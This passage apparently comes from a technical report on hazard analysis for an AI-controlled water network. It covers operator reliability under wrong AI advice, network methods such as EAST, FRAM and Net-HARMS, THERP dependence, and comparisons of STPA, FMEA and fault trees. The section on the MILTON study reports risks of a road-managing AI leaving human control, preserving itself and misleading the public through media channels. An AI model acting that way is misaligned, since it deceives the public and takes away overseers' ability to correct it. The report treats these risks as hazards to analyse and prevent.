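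Comparing lists that two analysts made independently gives a rough estimate of how many loss scenarios both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one analyst finds 40 scenarios and another finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second analyst has found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60 per cent. If the second analyst found the same share of all the scenarios, the total is about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. Together they have found 46, so about four are missing. The true number is probably higher, because a scenario that is hard for one analyst to find is usually hard for the other.

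## Analysing the people who supervise the AI

The event trees for the water zone used a probability of 0.1 that the operator would fail to correct an unsafe pump speed in time, or 0.5 if her screen showed a false reading. Neither figure was based on an analysis. "The operator takes over" appears in a tree as a single safeguard, but it requires one person to finish several tasks in time, perhaps at four in the morning and with wrong information.

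Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, divide an operator's response into four stages, which they take from ATHEANA, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission method for analysing human error. The operator notices that something is wrong, works out what it is, plans a response and carries it out. Each stage has typical errors, such as missing one alarm among many, blaming the wrong cause, misjudging the time left or skipping a step of the procedure. The utility cannot tell from a single probability for the whole response which stage to improve. If a reading froze, the water-zone operator would probably fail at the first stage, because everything on her screen would look normal, and a clearer takeover procedure would not help her.

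### Long waits and short experiments

Suppose an operator has to take over each of the four zones four times a year, and five operators share the shifts. Each operator then takes over about three times a year and spends the rest of her shifts watching pressures that require no action. People are poor at this kind of work. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more after the first half hour.

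Experiments on AI advice in control rooms involve much shorter waits. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. The analysis covers 87 of them. In two of the three scenarios, the fault began 60 seconds after the start. The other lasted 18 minutes and flooded participants with alarms. One group had no aids. A second had a system that filtered out less important alarms, a third also had on-screen procedures, and a fourth had both plus an AI that detected the fault early and listed recovery steps.

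The participants with the AI reacted and recovered faster than the third group in the two simpler scenarios. In the alarm flood they acknowledged more alarms, but no other measure differed significantly. The AI did not significantly change the rate of outright failure in any scenario. The alarm filter, a much simpler aid, did reduce failures in the flood (p = 0.034). This result is weak because the team made about 30 comparisons between each pair of groups, and one or two would give p < 0.05 by chance.

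The study's tables give p-values but not average times, so an analyst cannot use them to estimate how many minutes such an AI would save. No group or scenario was designed to test wrong advice.

In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) took body measurements from 41 participants on the same simulator, 21 of whom had the AI. Pupils widen with mental effort, and those of the AI group were 5 to 9 per cent narrower (p = 0.003). Pulse, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly. They conclude that the AI reduces mental load. This is probably right, but pupil width alone cannot show whether the AI made the work easier or operators had stopped checking its advice, which would also reduce their effort.

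### When the advice is wrong

Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a US research group, distinguishes two errors people make when relying on AI in safety reviews. In an error of omission, the reviewer does nothing because the system raised no alert. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows wrong guidance despite contrary evidence. The water-zone operator would make an error of omission if she ignored a resident's complaint because no alarm had sounded, and an error of commission if she accepted a low pump speed during a fire because the AI recommended it.

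The clearest measurements of this effect come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

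In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples of dark and light cells, some with help from a simulated AI that gave wrong advice on one type of sample. People without the AI got 4 per cent of those samples wrong, compared with 35 per cent for people who had it and 32 per cent for people who had it and had first read a warning about AI errors. The warning had little effect in this phase and somewhat more in the second, when the error rates on these samples were 24 per cent for the unwarned group, 15 per cent for the warned group and 6 per cent for people who had never had the AI. Individuals varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 40 percentage points in both AI groups, so a utility cannot tell from the average how its own night operator would behave.

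*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a much smaller effect in radiography. Wrong feedback lowered the participants' accuracy by 4.8 points, or 9.6 points among students. One likely reason is that the participants gave their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The people and tasks differed from those in the mammogram experiment, so the comparison doesn't prove that the order mattered. Still, forming a judgement before seeing the AI's is an easy precaution. A water-zone operator can't do this for a pump speed every five minutes, but she could do it before she hands a zone back to the AI.

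In the same radiography study, correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points, so a hospital whose AI is usually right could reasonably accept lower accuracy when the feedback is wrong. A hazard analyst still needs the figure for wrong feedback, because this branch of the tree starts after the AI has made a mistake.

### Lost skill and too little time

If each zone has its own telemetry server, and each server freezes 0.2 times a year, each of the five operators will see a frozen reading about once every six years. An operator may have practised handling one once, during training on an older version of the AI. CISA's warning that staff may lose their manual skills is plausible, but the control-room experiments lasted only minutes, so they could not measure how skills fade over years.

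One remedy is for each operator to run a zone by hand for an hour every month. The utility would lose a little of the electricity saving it bought the AI for, and it would have to mark those hours in the logs that the supplier uses for training.

Even a skilled operator who does everything properly needs enough time. Suppose the server freezes while the pressure is 5 bar, and the order sent every five minutes lowers the true pressure by 0.2 bar. The pressure drops below the safe minimum of 1.5 bar after 90 minutes. The first clue is a complaint about a weak shower, made an hour after the server froze, which leaves 30 minutes. The call centre takes 10 minutes to pass on the complaint, and the operator then spends 20 minutes ruling out a burst main and 3 taking over the pumps. If the standby pump has also failed, she is three minutes too late.

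An alert triggered after three orders with no visible effect on the pressure would reach her after about 20 minutes and leave her 70 minutes. Cho and Lee's proposed display for nuclear operators would show the time left before an automatic shutdown, along with a check on whether the sensors can be trusted. The water zone would need both, because a countdown based on the frozen reading would show no danger. Cho and Lee's paper covers only the design of the display, so it does not show whether operators decide faster or better with it.

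### Removing links around the operator

The analysis so far has followed one person through one emergency. Much of what she knows comes from other people, and a family of methods looks for hazards in those connections. Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) divides a drawing like the water zone's network of tasks, people and information into three separate networks. Its Broken Links version removes the connections one at a time:

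1. List the main tasks, and link two tasks if one follows, accompanies, influences or depends on the other.
2. List the people, machines and organisations, and link those that communicate.
3. List the information they need, and how one piece relates to another.
4. Write on each link in the first two networks the information that passes along it.
5. Remove each piece of information from each link in turn, and ask what follows.

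The table applies the last step to five of the water-zone operator's links.

| Link | Information removed | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Fire crew to operator | Which hydrants are open | She takes the drop in pressure for ordinary evening use and leaves the AI in control |
| Technician to operator | The standby pump is out of service | She waits for a pump that cannot start |
| Supplier to operator | A new model version is running | She trusts it in situations that only the old version handled well |
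| One operator to the next, at the end of a shift | One zone is under manual control | The new operator assumes that the AI is running the zone, and nobody adjusts the pumps when demand rises |
| Operator to repair crew | The pressure on her screen looks doubtful | The crew drives past a street gauge that would have settled the question |

The fourth row gives a hazard that does not appear in the earlier analyses of the zone. The control structure has a single box for whichever operator is on duty, so it has no arrow from one operator to the next. The remedy could be as simple as a light on the desk for every zone under manual control.

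The method can also miss weaknesses that don't involve a broken link. When the server freezes, readings keep arriving, but they are wrong. An analyst who asks only what happens when information is missing would overlook this, the zone's worst weakness, and should therefore ask what happens if information is false or late. The analyst also cannot remove a link that never existed, such as one from the fire crew to the AI. The third and fourth steps should expose that gap if the analyst lists the information each task needs before checking what it receives.

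### An AI that manages a state's roads

McLean, King and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, used EAST Broken Links on a much larger invented system. They imagined MILTON, an AI with the broad abilities of a person that manages road transport in one Australian state in about 2050. MILTON controls driverless vehicles, road signs and surveillance systems. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it.

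The research team first held three online workshops to work out what such a system would do. Six of the eight authors then spent two days drawing the networks, using the workshop results, published research and a control structure of the present Australian road system. The other two reviewed the networks, and the team revised them until everyone agreed. The finished model had 5 main tasks with 37 sub-tasks, a total of 33 people, machines and organisations, and 41 kinds of information. One analyst broke the links and a second reviewed the results.

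The team identified 363 risks, 141 from links between tasks and 222 from links between MILTON and others. They sorted the risks by type, and a risk could have several types, so the totals in the table add up to more than 363.

| Type of risk | Between tasks | Between MILTON and others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
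| Design | 0 | 26 | 26 |
| MILTON leaves human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Economy | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| MILTON preserves itself | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The entries on human control are the most relevant to supervision. In one, MILTON's plans do not reach the people who monitor it, so they cannot compare those plans with what it is supposed to do. The water zone has a milder version of this problem. The AI acts on a demand forecast that the operator never sees, so she does not learn that the forecast was wrong until the pressure changes.

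Drawing the networks was enough to show that MILTON had no direct connection to cyclists, motorcyclists or pedestrians and would have to influence them through apps, radio and social media. McLean and colleagues point out that it could use the same channels to mislead the public in pursuit of its goals.

The total of 363 risks is less meaningful than it first seems. Traffic status that fails to reach public transport companies is one entry, and traffic status that fails to reach drivers of partly automated cars is another. A team that drew 60 actors instead of 33 would probably have found more risks in the same road system. Many entries also add little beyond the fact that a task suffers without the information it needs. The description of the network is also inconsistent. According to the paper, the network includes only MILTON's own links to other actors. There can be at most 64 of these,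 but the published total is 546.

Above all, MILTON does not exist, so no accident record can show which of the 363 risks would have occurred or what the team missed. McLean and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody outside the team validated the networks or the risks. The study is good evidence that a small team can apply the method to an AI-managed service before anyone builds it. A reliability test of STPA, EAST Broken Links and Net-HARMS has addressed the separate question of whether different analysts would produce similar lists.

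### Combinations of tasks and ordinary variation

The Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System (Net-HARMS), which Dallat, Salmon and Goode published in 2018, is a method for finding risks that arise when a problem in one task affects another. The analyst breaks the work down into tasks and links them in a network. For each task, the analyst uses a list of prompts to identify what could go wrong, such as someone leaving the task out, doing it late or badly, or passing on the wrong information. The analyst then follows every link from that task and asks what new risk the problem creates in the linked task.

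In the water zone, one task is to service the standby pump. The prompt "late" gives a simple risk, that the pump is still out of service when the shift changes at ten. The next linked task is the handover. The outgoing operator wrote in her notes at half past nine that the pump would be back by ten, so the incoming operator believes she has a standby pump. When a fire crew phones, she tells them they can open three hydrants. The late servicing and the early note were both harmless alone, and an analyst who examined the tasks separately would probably have given each a low priority.

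The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed, doesn't require anything to go wrong. The analyst describes each activity as people actually do it and records six things about it:

- the input that starts it
- the output it produces
- the conditions that must hold first
- the resources it uses
- whatever controls it, such as a procedure
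- the time available

The output of one activity becomes an input, resource or condition of another. The analyst then estimates how much each output normally varies, for example in its timing, and looks for places where the variations could add up.

Suppose water pressure becomes dangerously low 12 minutes after the hydrants are opened at a fire. The crew phones the control room after two to six minutes, depending on how busy they are with the fire. The operator takes one to eight minutes to answer because she has other zones and calls to handle, then one to three minutes to raise the pump speed. The whole response takes 4 minutes on a quiet night but 17 on a bad one, which is too long even though everyone has worked as they usually do. A separate phone line that gets the fire service an answer within two minutes would reduce the worst case to 11 minutes.

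An analyst using a fault tree would look for the error that caused the delay, but there was none. FRAM suits such cases, but its results depend heavily on how honestly people describe their work. An operator whose procedure requires her to answer within two minutes may not volunteer that she sometimes takes eight.

### Where these methods meet STPA

STPA would find some of the same problems, because removing the link from the fire crew to the operator is much the same as finding missing feedback in a control structure. *Systems-Based Hazards Analysis Integrates Human Factors* (Grattan, 2022) describes an extension of STPA called Engineering for Humans, which examines in detail what a human controller believes about the process. Grattan is a process safety engineer at a consultancy, and his column explains the method but doesn't test it.

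In practice, researchers mix the approaches. *Managing the risks associated with technological disruption in the road transport system* (Read, McLean and colleagues, 2024) provided the control structure behind the MILTON networks. It used STAMP, the accident theory behind STPA, to find gaps in how Australia manages new road technology. One gap was in monitoring how people change their behaviour once the technology arrives. A human-factors analyst would also have looked for such changes, since an operator who comes to trust the AI after it performs well for a year is changing her behaviour too.

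The human-factors methods are most useful for finding problems in how people coordinate or in their total workload. They bring out the handover at ten o'clock, the note on the whiteboard and the four zones that one person has to watch. An STPA team could include these, but the standard questions cover one command at a time, and each command may be manageable until three are needed at once. The human-factors methods, however, would not show that the limiter blocks a gradual recovery.

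### Putting a probability on the operator

Unlike these qualitative methods, human reliability analysis gives the number that the event tree needs. In THERP, the handbook method that supplies BAHAMAS with its error rates, the analyst splits a job into small steps, such as reading a display or turning a switch. The handbook gives a basic error probability for each kind of step. The analyst adjusts these probabilities for conditions such as stress, then combines the steps in a tree.

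THERP also corrects for dependence, where one person's error makes another's more likely. Suppose two operators watch the same alarm panel, and each has a 0.1 probability of missing a certain alarm. If they work independently, the probability that both miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But if the first operator ignores the alarm, the second may well assume that it is false. THERP has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the probability that the second person fails given that the first has failed.

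| Dependence | Formula | Second operator misses it, given that the first did | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.229 | 0.0229 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Under high dependence, if the first operator misses the alarm, the second misses it with probability (1 + p)/2. With p = 0.1 this is 0.55, so both operators miss the alarm with probability 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055, more than five times the 0.01 for independent operators. The second operator's probability of failure cannot fall below 0.5, however skilled she is, so adding her at most halves the risk of a missed alarm.

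This matters if the water utility considers hiring a second operator. With a shared false reading, one operator fails with probability 0.5 and the hazard occurs 0.002 times a year, twice the utility's target. If the second operator failed independently of the first, both would fail with probability 0.25 and the hazard would occur 0.001 times a year, which exactly meets the target. But both operators look at the same frozen reading of 5 bar. Under high dependence, the second fails with probability 0.75 once the first has failed, so both fail with probability 0.375 and the hazard occurs 0.0015 times a year, still above the target.

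A separate pressure gauge on the first operator's desk would reduce the risk more. If it brought her probability of failure back to 0.1, the hazard would occur 0.2 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0004 times a year, which is well within the target. The utility would not have to hire anyone.

### Old error rates and new control rooms

The THERP handbook dates from 1983 and describes control rooms with dials, switches and paper procedures. Some of its figures probably still apply, because an operator can press the wrong button on a touchscreen much as she could turn the wrong switch, and can still skip a line in a list. Simulator tests of HRA give some idea of how accurate such figures are for conventional tasks.

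An operator who supervises an AI must sometimes reject a plausible recommendation from a system that is nearly always right, a task there was little reason for the handbook to cover. Her errors then depend on the AI's. Her position is much like that of the second person at the alarm panel, so an analyst might try applying the dependence formulas to her.

The mammogram experiment allows a rough check of the dependence formulas. Very experienced radiologists made errors on about 18 per cent of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 55 per cent when it was wrong. High dependence predicts (1 + 0.18)/2, or 59 per cent, which is close to the second figure. For inexperienced radiologists the same formula predicts 60 per cent, but they got 80 per cent wrong. In the cell experiment, people without the AI got 4 per cent wrong, so moderate dependence predicts 18 per cent and high dependence 52.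 The two groups with the AI were between these, at 32 and 35 per cent.

This check is limited because the radiologists' 18 per cent error rate comes from cases in which the suggestion was right, and they would probably have made more errors with no suggestion. Reading mammograms and cell samples is also very different from supervising pumps. Even so, every group given wrong advice did worse than moderate dependence would predict. An analyst with no better data should therefore start by assuming high dependence between the AI and its supervisor, and require the utility to demonstrate any independence it claims.

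Better data would have to come from operators. Amazu and colleagues criticise existing HRA methods for relying on expert assessment, and suggest using records that control systems already keep, such as how quickly operators respond and how many alarms they acknowledge. The water utility could log how long each operator looks at a recommendation before approving it. If an operator approved two hundred recommendations after two seconds each, that would suggest she no longer checks them, though the log could not show what she would do if one were wrong.

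The choice of participants also matters. The NRC ran its control-room experiments first with novices and then with formerly licensed operators, to find out whether the first results held for other groups. Most participants in the formaldehyde experiments were students. They may perform worse than real supervisors, since experience helped the radiologists resist wrong advice. But they may also perform better, because they have not spent years seeing the AI be right, which could make a supervisor less watchful.

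A utility could test this in its training simulator by freezing the pressure reading without warning the operators. Suppose 20 operators from several utilities take part and 8 do not correct the pump speed in time. The estimated probability of failure is 0.4, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.19 to 0.64. Using that interval in the event tree gives a hazard frequency of 0.0008 to 0.0026 times a year, a range that includes the target of 0.001. The true failure rate is probably higher than the rate in the test, because people in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

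## Choosing a method by what each finds on the same system

A small utility may not have the staff to do a fault tree analysis, an STPA and a human-factors study for every zone. To choose among them, it needs to know what each would find that the others would miss. The most direct evidence comes from researchers who applied several methods to the same system and compared the results.

Few researchers have evaluated hazard analysis methods, which Leveson (2004) finds surprising given how widely the methods are used. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* describes three ways to evaluate them. Researchers can compare an analysis with what later happens in operation, collect incidents and check which methods would have found their causes, or run several methods on one system and compare the lists of hazards. Comparing lists is the easiest because it needs no accident records. But a longer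 list may contain more real hazards or just more entries, and the comparison alone cannot show which.

### Nine reports from 21 students

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with fault trees and with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method that industry still uses widely. In an FMEA, the analyst lists the ways each part of the system could fail, the likely causes and the effect on the whole system. In the water zone, the telemetry server could stop sending readings or keep repeating an old one. An analyst who traced the repeated reading to the AI, the limiter and the operator's screen would find the zone's worst weakness fairly quickly. The same analyst would probably miss the low pressure during a fire, because no part fails.

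Twenty-one students at the University of Stuttgart, in three groups of seven, analysed the software that controls a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time, so a strong group could not raise the results of only one method. The groups trained in each method for two hours, then had two hours to write safety requirements for the software, such as keeping the doors shut while the train is moving.

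| Method | Mean recall | Mean coverage | Mean time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.700 | 116 |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.633 | 94 |
| Fault tree | 0.231 | 0.400 | 88 |

Coverage is the share of requirement types that a method found, such as those about missing inputs or wrong outputs. (The paper's text gives 0.60 for FMEA and 0.30 for fault trees, which are the medians.)

Recall normally means the share of the right answers that a search finds. Nobody had a list of the real hazards of these systems, so Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided the number of requirements from each method by the number from all three. The three mean recall values add up to exactly 1. They would add up to more than 1 if two methods had found the same requirement and the team had counted it only once in the total. Either no two methods ever produced the same requirement, which is unlikely for a train door, or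 the team counted duplicates separately. The team probably counted duplicates separately, which would make recall each method's share of all the entries.

Recall is easy to inflate when it is calculated as a group's share of all the requirements listed. Suppose three groups list 44, 33 and 23 requirements for one system. If the first group splits ten of its entries in two, it has 54 out of 110, and its recall rises from 0.44 to 0.49 although it has found nothing new.

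The means also rest on only nine reports, three for each method, because each group merged its members' lists into one report. The differences in recall were statistically significant (p = 0.001 between STPA and fault trees, and 0.021 between STPA and FMEA), but one group that tended to write short entries could have moved a mean noticeably.

The groups that used STPA took 116 of the 120 minutes available, so some of them may have run out of time. They produced roughly 45 per cent more entries per minute than the groups that used fault trees and about 10 per cent more than those that used FMEA, although Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call fault trees and FMEA more efficient because they took less time.

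The task suited STPA. The students earned credit for software requirements but not for minimal cut sets or probabilities, which are the main reasons to draw a fault tree. The scheme for sorting requirements into types came partly from Leveson's book on STPA. One of the three people who piloted the experiment, all from Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's research group, was developing software for STPA, though Abdulkhaleq and Wagner did not invent the method. The experiment is reasonable evidence that STPA prompts beginners to write more software requirements in an afternoon, but a utility cannot tell from it how many of those requirements would prevent an accident.

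### Whether STPA finds everything the older methods find

STPA's developers have claimed that it finds what other methods find and more, which is a much stronger claim than that it produces longer lists. In 2004, Leveson hypothesized that STPA would cover everything in an expert fault tree, and she hoped it would cover more. She also described the results of HAZOP, the deviation-based method, as a subset of STPA's. In a 2014 study of a Japanese cargo spacecraft, she and her colleagues concluded that STPA had found all the causes in the existing fault trees and FMEA, as well as additional ones. If this is true in general, a utility could use STPA alone to find hazards and draw trees only to calculate frequencies.

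Leveson tested her hypothesis on TCAS II, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. MITRE, a US research organisation, had built a fault tree of the system for the Federal Aviation Administration. The tree had nearly 300 boxes for a single hazard, a near mid-air collision. Leveson considered it the best fault tree she had seen for a complex system that relies on software.

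She concluded that STPA had identified more unsafe commands and explained them in more depth. MITRE's analysts had ended one branch at a pilot who takes the wrong action because of the information on the cockpit display, and had labelled this a human-factors problem. An STPA analyst would also ask what was missing, wrong or misleading on the display. MITRE's analysts had ended another branch at a message that TCAS fails to send, without asking why it fails to send it.

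The tree also lacked the causes of the worst accident related to TCAS. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Lake Constance after one crew received conflicting instructions from TCAS and an air traffic controller, and followed the controller. Leveson's STPA included this problem because analysts using the method look for conflicting commands from different controllers. She concedes that she already knew about the accident and that hindsight may have helped.

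This is weak support for the claim. Leveson developed STPA and also judged how well it did. She gives examples in which it went further than the fault tree, but she doesn't match the tree's boxes to STPA's findings one by one, so a reader can't check whether STPA covered them all. MITRE's analysts also started by listing each component's incorrect control actions, as an STPA team would, so much of the difference may come from where the two teams stopped asking questions. Leveson writes that much of an STPA could be drawn as a fault tree.

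Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, note that STPA's own developers had carried out earlier comparisons of this kind. Sulaman and Beer's team had developed neither method. They studied a car system that warns the driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. Sulaman had already analysed it with STPA. Beer, a consultant with long industry experience, then carried out an FMEA from the same documents without reviewing Sulaman's results.

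STPA gave 22 hazards and FMEA gave 21. (Most of them are faults or unsafe commands rather than hazards in the strict sense.) After matching the two lists, the team had 30 distinct hazards:

| Found by | Hazards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 11 | The collision controller does not receive the signal that an object is ahead |
| STPA only | 11 | The automatic brakes come on when there is no need |
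| FMEA only | 8 | The car fails to switch from automatic to manual braking |

The paper's text gives 13 shared hazards and 9 found only by STPA. The 13 shared hazards are FMEA entries, and they correspond to 11 STPA hazards because two of the STPA hazards each matched two FMEA entries.

STPA missed 8 of the 19 distinct hazards that FMEA found. The eight included an attacker impersonating one of the car's sensors. The team classified five of them as software hazards, which counts against the common view that FMEA cannot deal with software. Neither method found any human errors, which the team attributes to how little the driver has to do in this system.

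The methods differed more in what they recorded about each hazard. For many failures, Beer's FMEA gave the cause only as a software defect. Using STPA, Sulaman separated causes such as a lost signal, a late signal and a controller with an incomplete model of the car. The FMEA, however, ranked the failures. Beer scored each from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the three scores. The ranking can mislead, as the team acknowledges. The attacker scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, below a warning display that fails (3 × 3 × 2 = 18), although a driver without a warning still has the automatic brakes.

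Each list was also incomplete. The fish-in-a-lake estimate used earlier for two STPA analysts applies here too. FMEA found 11 of STPA's 22 hazards, or half. If the 19 hazards FMEA found are half of all hazards, the total is about 38, and about eight are on neither list.

*Applying System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) to Hazard Analysis* (Song, 2012), a master's thesis at McMaster University, gives the claim more support. Ontario Power Generation had analysed the computerised shutdown systems of its Darlington nuclear plant with FMEA and fault trees, and wanted to know whether a newer method would improve on them. Song, who had not developed STPA, applied it to the signal that should stop the reactor when its power is too high, which is one function in one channel of one shutdown system. The thesis compares the STPA results with the original FMEA for that function but not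 with the fault tree.

Here, STPA found essentially all the causes in the original FMEA. It also found others, but Song judged that these "were not significant". None revealed a hazard that the plant had ignored, because other safety studies had already covered them. Song still preferred STPA because its steps guide the analyst more clearly.

New hazards were hard to find at Darlington because the function is narrow and several teams of nuclear engineers had already studied the system. STPA would probably add more to the first analysis of an AI controller that changes every three months than it did at Darlington. I infer this from how the methods work, since none of these comparisons involved a learned controller.

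A utility needs to know what its own team will find, and the car study suggests that a team using only STPA will miss hazards that an FMEA would catch. Supporters of the stronger claim could plausibly reply that Sulaman, rather than STPA, was at fault for the eight hazards missing from the study. Analysts using STPA consider why a safe command might have no effect, and that question could well have led Sulaman to the manual brakes. But this reply would make the claim impossible to refute, since any miss could be the analyst's fault.

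It is less certain how much of the gain comes from the second method. Adding the FMEA to the STPA lengthened the car's list from 22 hazards to 30. But Beer and Sulaman had different experience, so a second person using STPA might have added just as many. Separating the effect of the method from that of the analyst would require several teams to apply each method to the same system, which none of the comparisons described here did.

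### STPA and FRAM on shared infrastructure

FMEA and fault trees look for failures. FRAM, a less similar alternative to STPA, looks for ordinary variations that add up. Demmer, Tecklenburg and colleagues (2025) compared STPA and FRAM in *Comparative Analysis of STPA and FRAM*, presented at the European Safety and Reliability Conference (ESREL). The team, from the German Aerospace Center, had invented neither method. One member used STPA and another used FRAM, and they exchanged results only after both had finished their models.

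The system was a published mathematical model of shared infrastructure. People pay fees to use something like a canal, which gives them access to a resource such as water, and a public provider pays to maintain the canal. Using STPA, the analyst found three control loops and asked which decisions could make them collapse. For example, if the provider spends too little, the canal deteriorates, its users earn less, and some leave. The provider then has less reason to invest, so the canal deteriorates further.

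With FRAM, the analyst described the same system as a sequence of activities and conditions, and considered what would happen if each became stronger or weaker. One condition was political will. If it grows, the project overcomes administrative difficulties faster, and if it fades, the project may slow down or stop. The unsafe actions in the STPA concerned fees, maintenance and overuse, not political will.

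Demmer and colleagues conclude that STPA represents how people plan work, while FRAM aims to represent how they carry it out. Their study could not really test this because the system consisted of equations and a written description, with no operators who might have reported doing the job differently. They also do not count findings, so the comparison shows what kinds of question each method raises but not which method finds more.

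The team was particularly interested in delays, which neither method's diagram made obvious. In FRAM, the analyst has to know beforehand what a delay would do and build that into the model. Demmer and colleagues also write that STPA's step for finding unsafe control actions does not explicitly consider how a missing or delayed command affects the system. This criticism is too harsh, since STPA analysts check for both missing and late commands.

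Song considered FRAM for Darlington but rejected it because the shutdown system has one main function, while FRAM needs many interdependent activities. Song also objected that analysts have no common standard for rating how variable an activity is, and no clear procedure for finding the dangerous combinations. Demmer and colleagues accept that two analysts may produce different FRAM models of the same process. Song thought FRAM would suit a pharmacy, where staff register a prescription, fetch the drug, check the dose and talk to the customer. The fire crew's phone call to the water utility is a similar chain of work by several people, so FRAM suits it much better than it suits the limiter.

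### Matching the method to the question

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the electricity industry, tried six hazard analysis methods on nuclear control systems and concluded that none was enough alone. In the car study, too, each method missed hazards that the other found. EPRI has since combined STPA with fault trees in a procedure called HAZCADS, and its blind test against a real event is stronger evidence than a comparison of hazard lists. Most utilities can't run six methods, so they have to choose based on the question that matters most to them.

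A utility that must meet a numerical target needs event trees and fault trees, because STPA, FRAM and the network methods do not calculate a frequency. Song decided against a fault tree for Darlington partly because nobody could supply reliable probabilities for the software and the operator. A small change in some inputs can also change the result greatly. These are good reasons to report a range rather than a single number, but not to use STPA instead.

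For a new design, STPA can come before FMEA. An STPA team can start from a coarse drawing of who controls what, while an FMEA needs a list of parts, which may not exist yet. Starting with STPA lets the team set requirements while the design is still easy to change. Once engineers have chosen the pumps, sensors and servers, an FMEA is a fairly quick way to catch failures of single parts. It does not cover combinations of failures, which need a fault tree.

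STPA is also the best starting point for harm that arises from interactions between working parts, such as a limiter that blocks the AI's recovery. In the car study, two of the 11 hazards that only STPA found involved interactions between components, compared with none of the eight that only FMEA found. Those numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with how the methods work, since an FMEA analyst examines one part at a time.

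None of these comparisons measured how well a method identifies operator overload. Leveson writes that the modelling language she used with STPA in 2004 did not cover fatigue, stress or workload, and that analysts would have to add them with other tools. A utility concerned about overload should start with a network of tasks and people, or with FRAM, and then test the operators in a simulator.

The closest example to the water zone for organisational causes is Leveson's own analysis of the public water system in Ontario. The hazard was that the public would be exposed to contaminants such as *E. coli*. Her control structure started at the wells and went up through the operators and the local utilities commission to three provincial ministries and the provincial government. An FMEA of the pumps would include none of these institutions.

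She also added a simulation of how safety controls weaken over time. In the water zone, a year without incidents might persuade managers to cut the operators' practice hours. The electricity bill would stay low and nothing would seem to get worse, so they might cut the hours again. A control structure shows that managers set the hours and receive little feedback about safety, but it takes a simulation to show how several small cuts could add up. As with TCAS, Leveson had hindsight, because she drew on a detailed report about a serious contamination accident in the province.

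The recommendations in the table are based partly on these comparisons and partly on how the methods work. The recommendations on workload and organisations have the least evidence.

| What the utility wants to know | Start with | What that leaves out | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the hazard occur less often than a numerical target? | Event trees and fault trees | Harmful commands that nobody thought to include | STPA to look for those commands, and human reliability analysis for the operator's figure |
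| What could go wrong with a new design? | STPA on a coarse control structure | Failures of parts that engineers have not chosen yet | FMEA once there is a list of parts |
| How could software and equipment cause harm while working as designed? | STPA | How likely each scenario is, and which instruments several controllers share | A note of the instrument behind each feedback arrow, and fault trees for the scenarios with usable data |
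| Can the operator keep up? | A task network such as EAST, or FRAM | How the controller and the limiter interact | A simulator test with several tasks at once |
| How could managers, suppliers or regulators make the system unsafe? | STPA with all of them in the control structure | Slow changes, and work that differs from the procedures | A simulation of changes over time, and interviews with the people who do the work |

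## Combining the methods and keeping the analysis current

A utility that uses both STPA and fault trees can end up with two sets of results that do not fit together. Nuclear engineers in the United States have developed two procedures for adding the harmful commands identified in an STPA to a fault tree. They designed both procedures for conventional digital controls, but most of the steps also apply to a learned controller.

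### How HAZCADS puts commands into a fault tree

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, developed Hazard and Consequence Analysis for Digital Systems (HAZCADS) with EPRI, which has since taken it over. Williams and Clark (2019), in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis*, describe six steps:

1. Collect the plant's drawings, the design of its digital system and data on known hazards.
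2. Draw the control structure on top of the piping diagram and the map of the data network, which different teams usually keep apart.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions, as in an ordinary STPA.
4. Build an ordinary fault tree of equipment failures. Another team can do this during steps 2 and 3.
5. Insert the unsafe control actions into the tree. An order to close a valve at the wrong moment, for example, would go beside "valve sticks shut" under the same OR gate.
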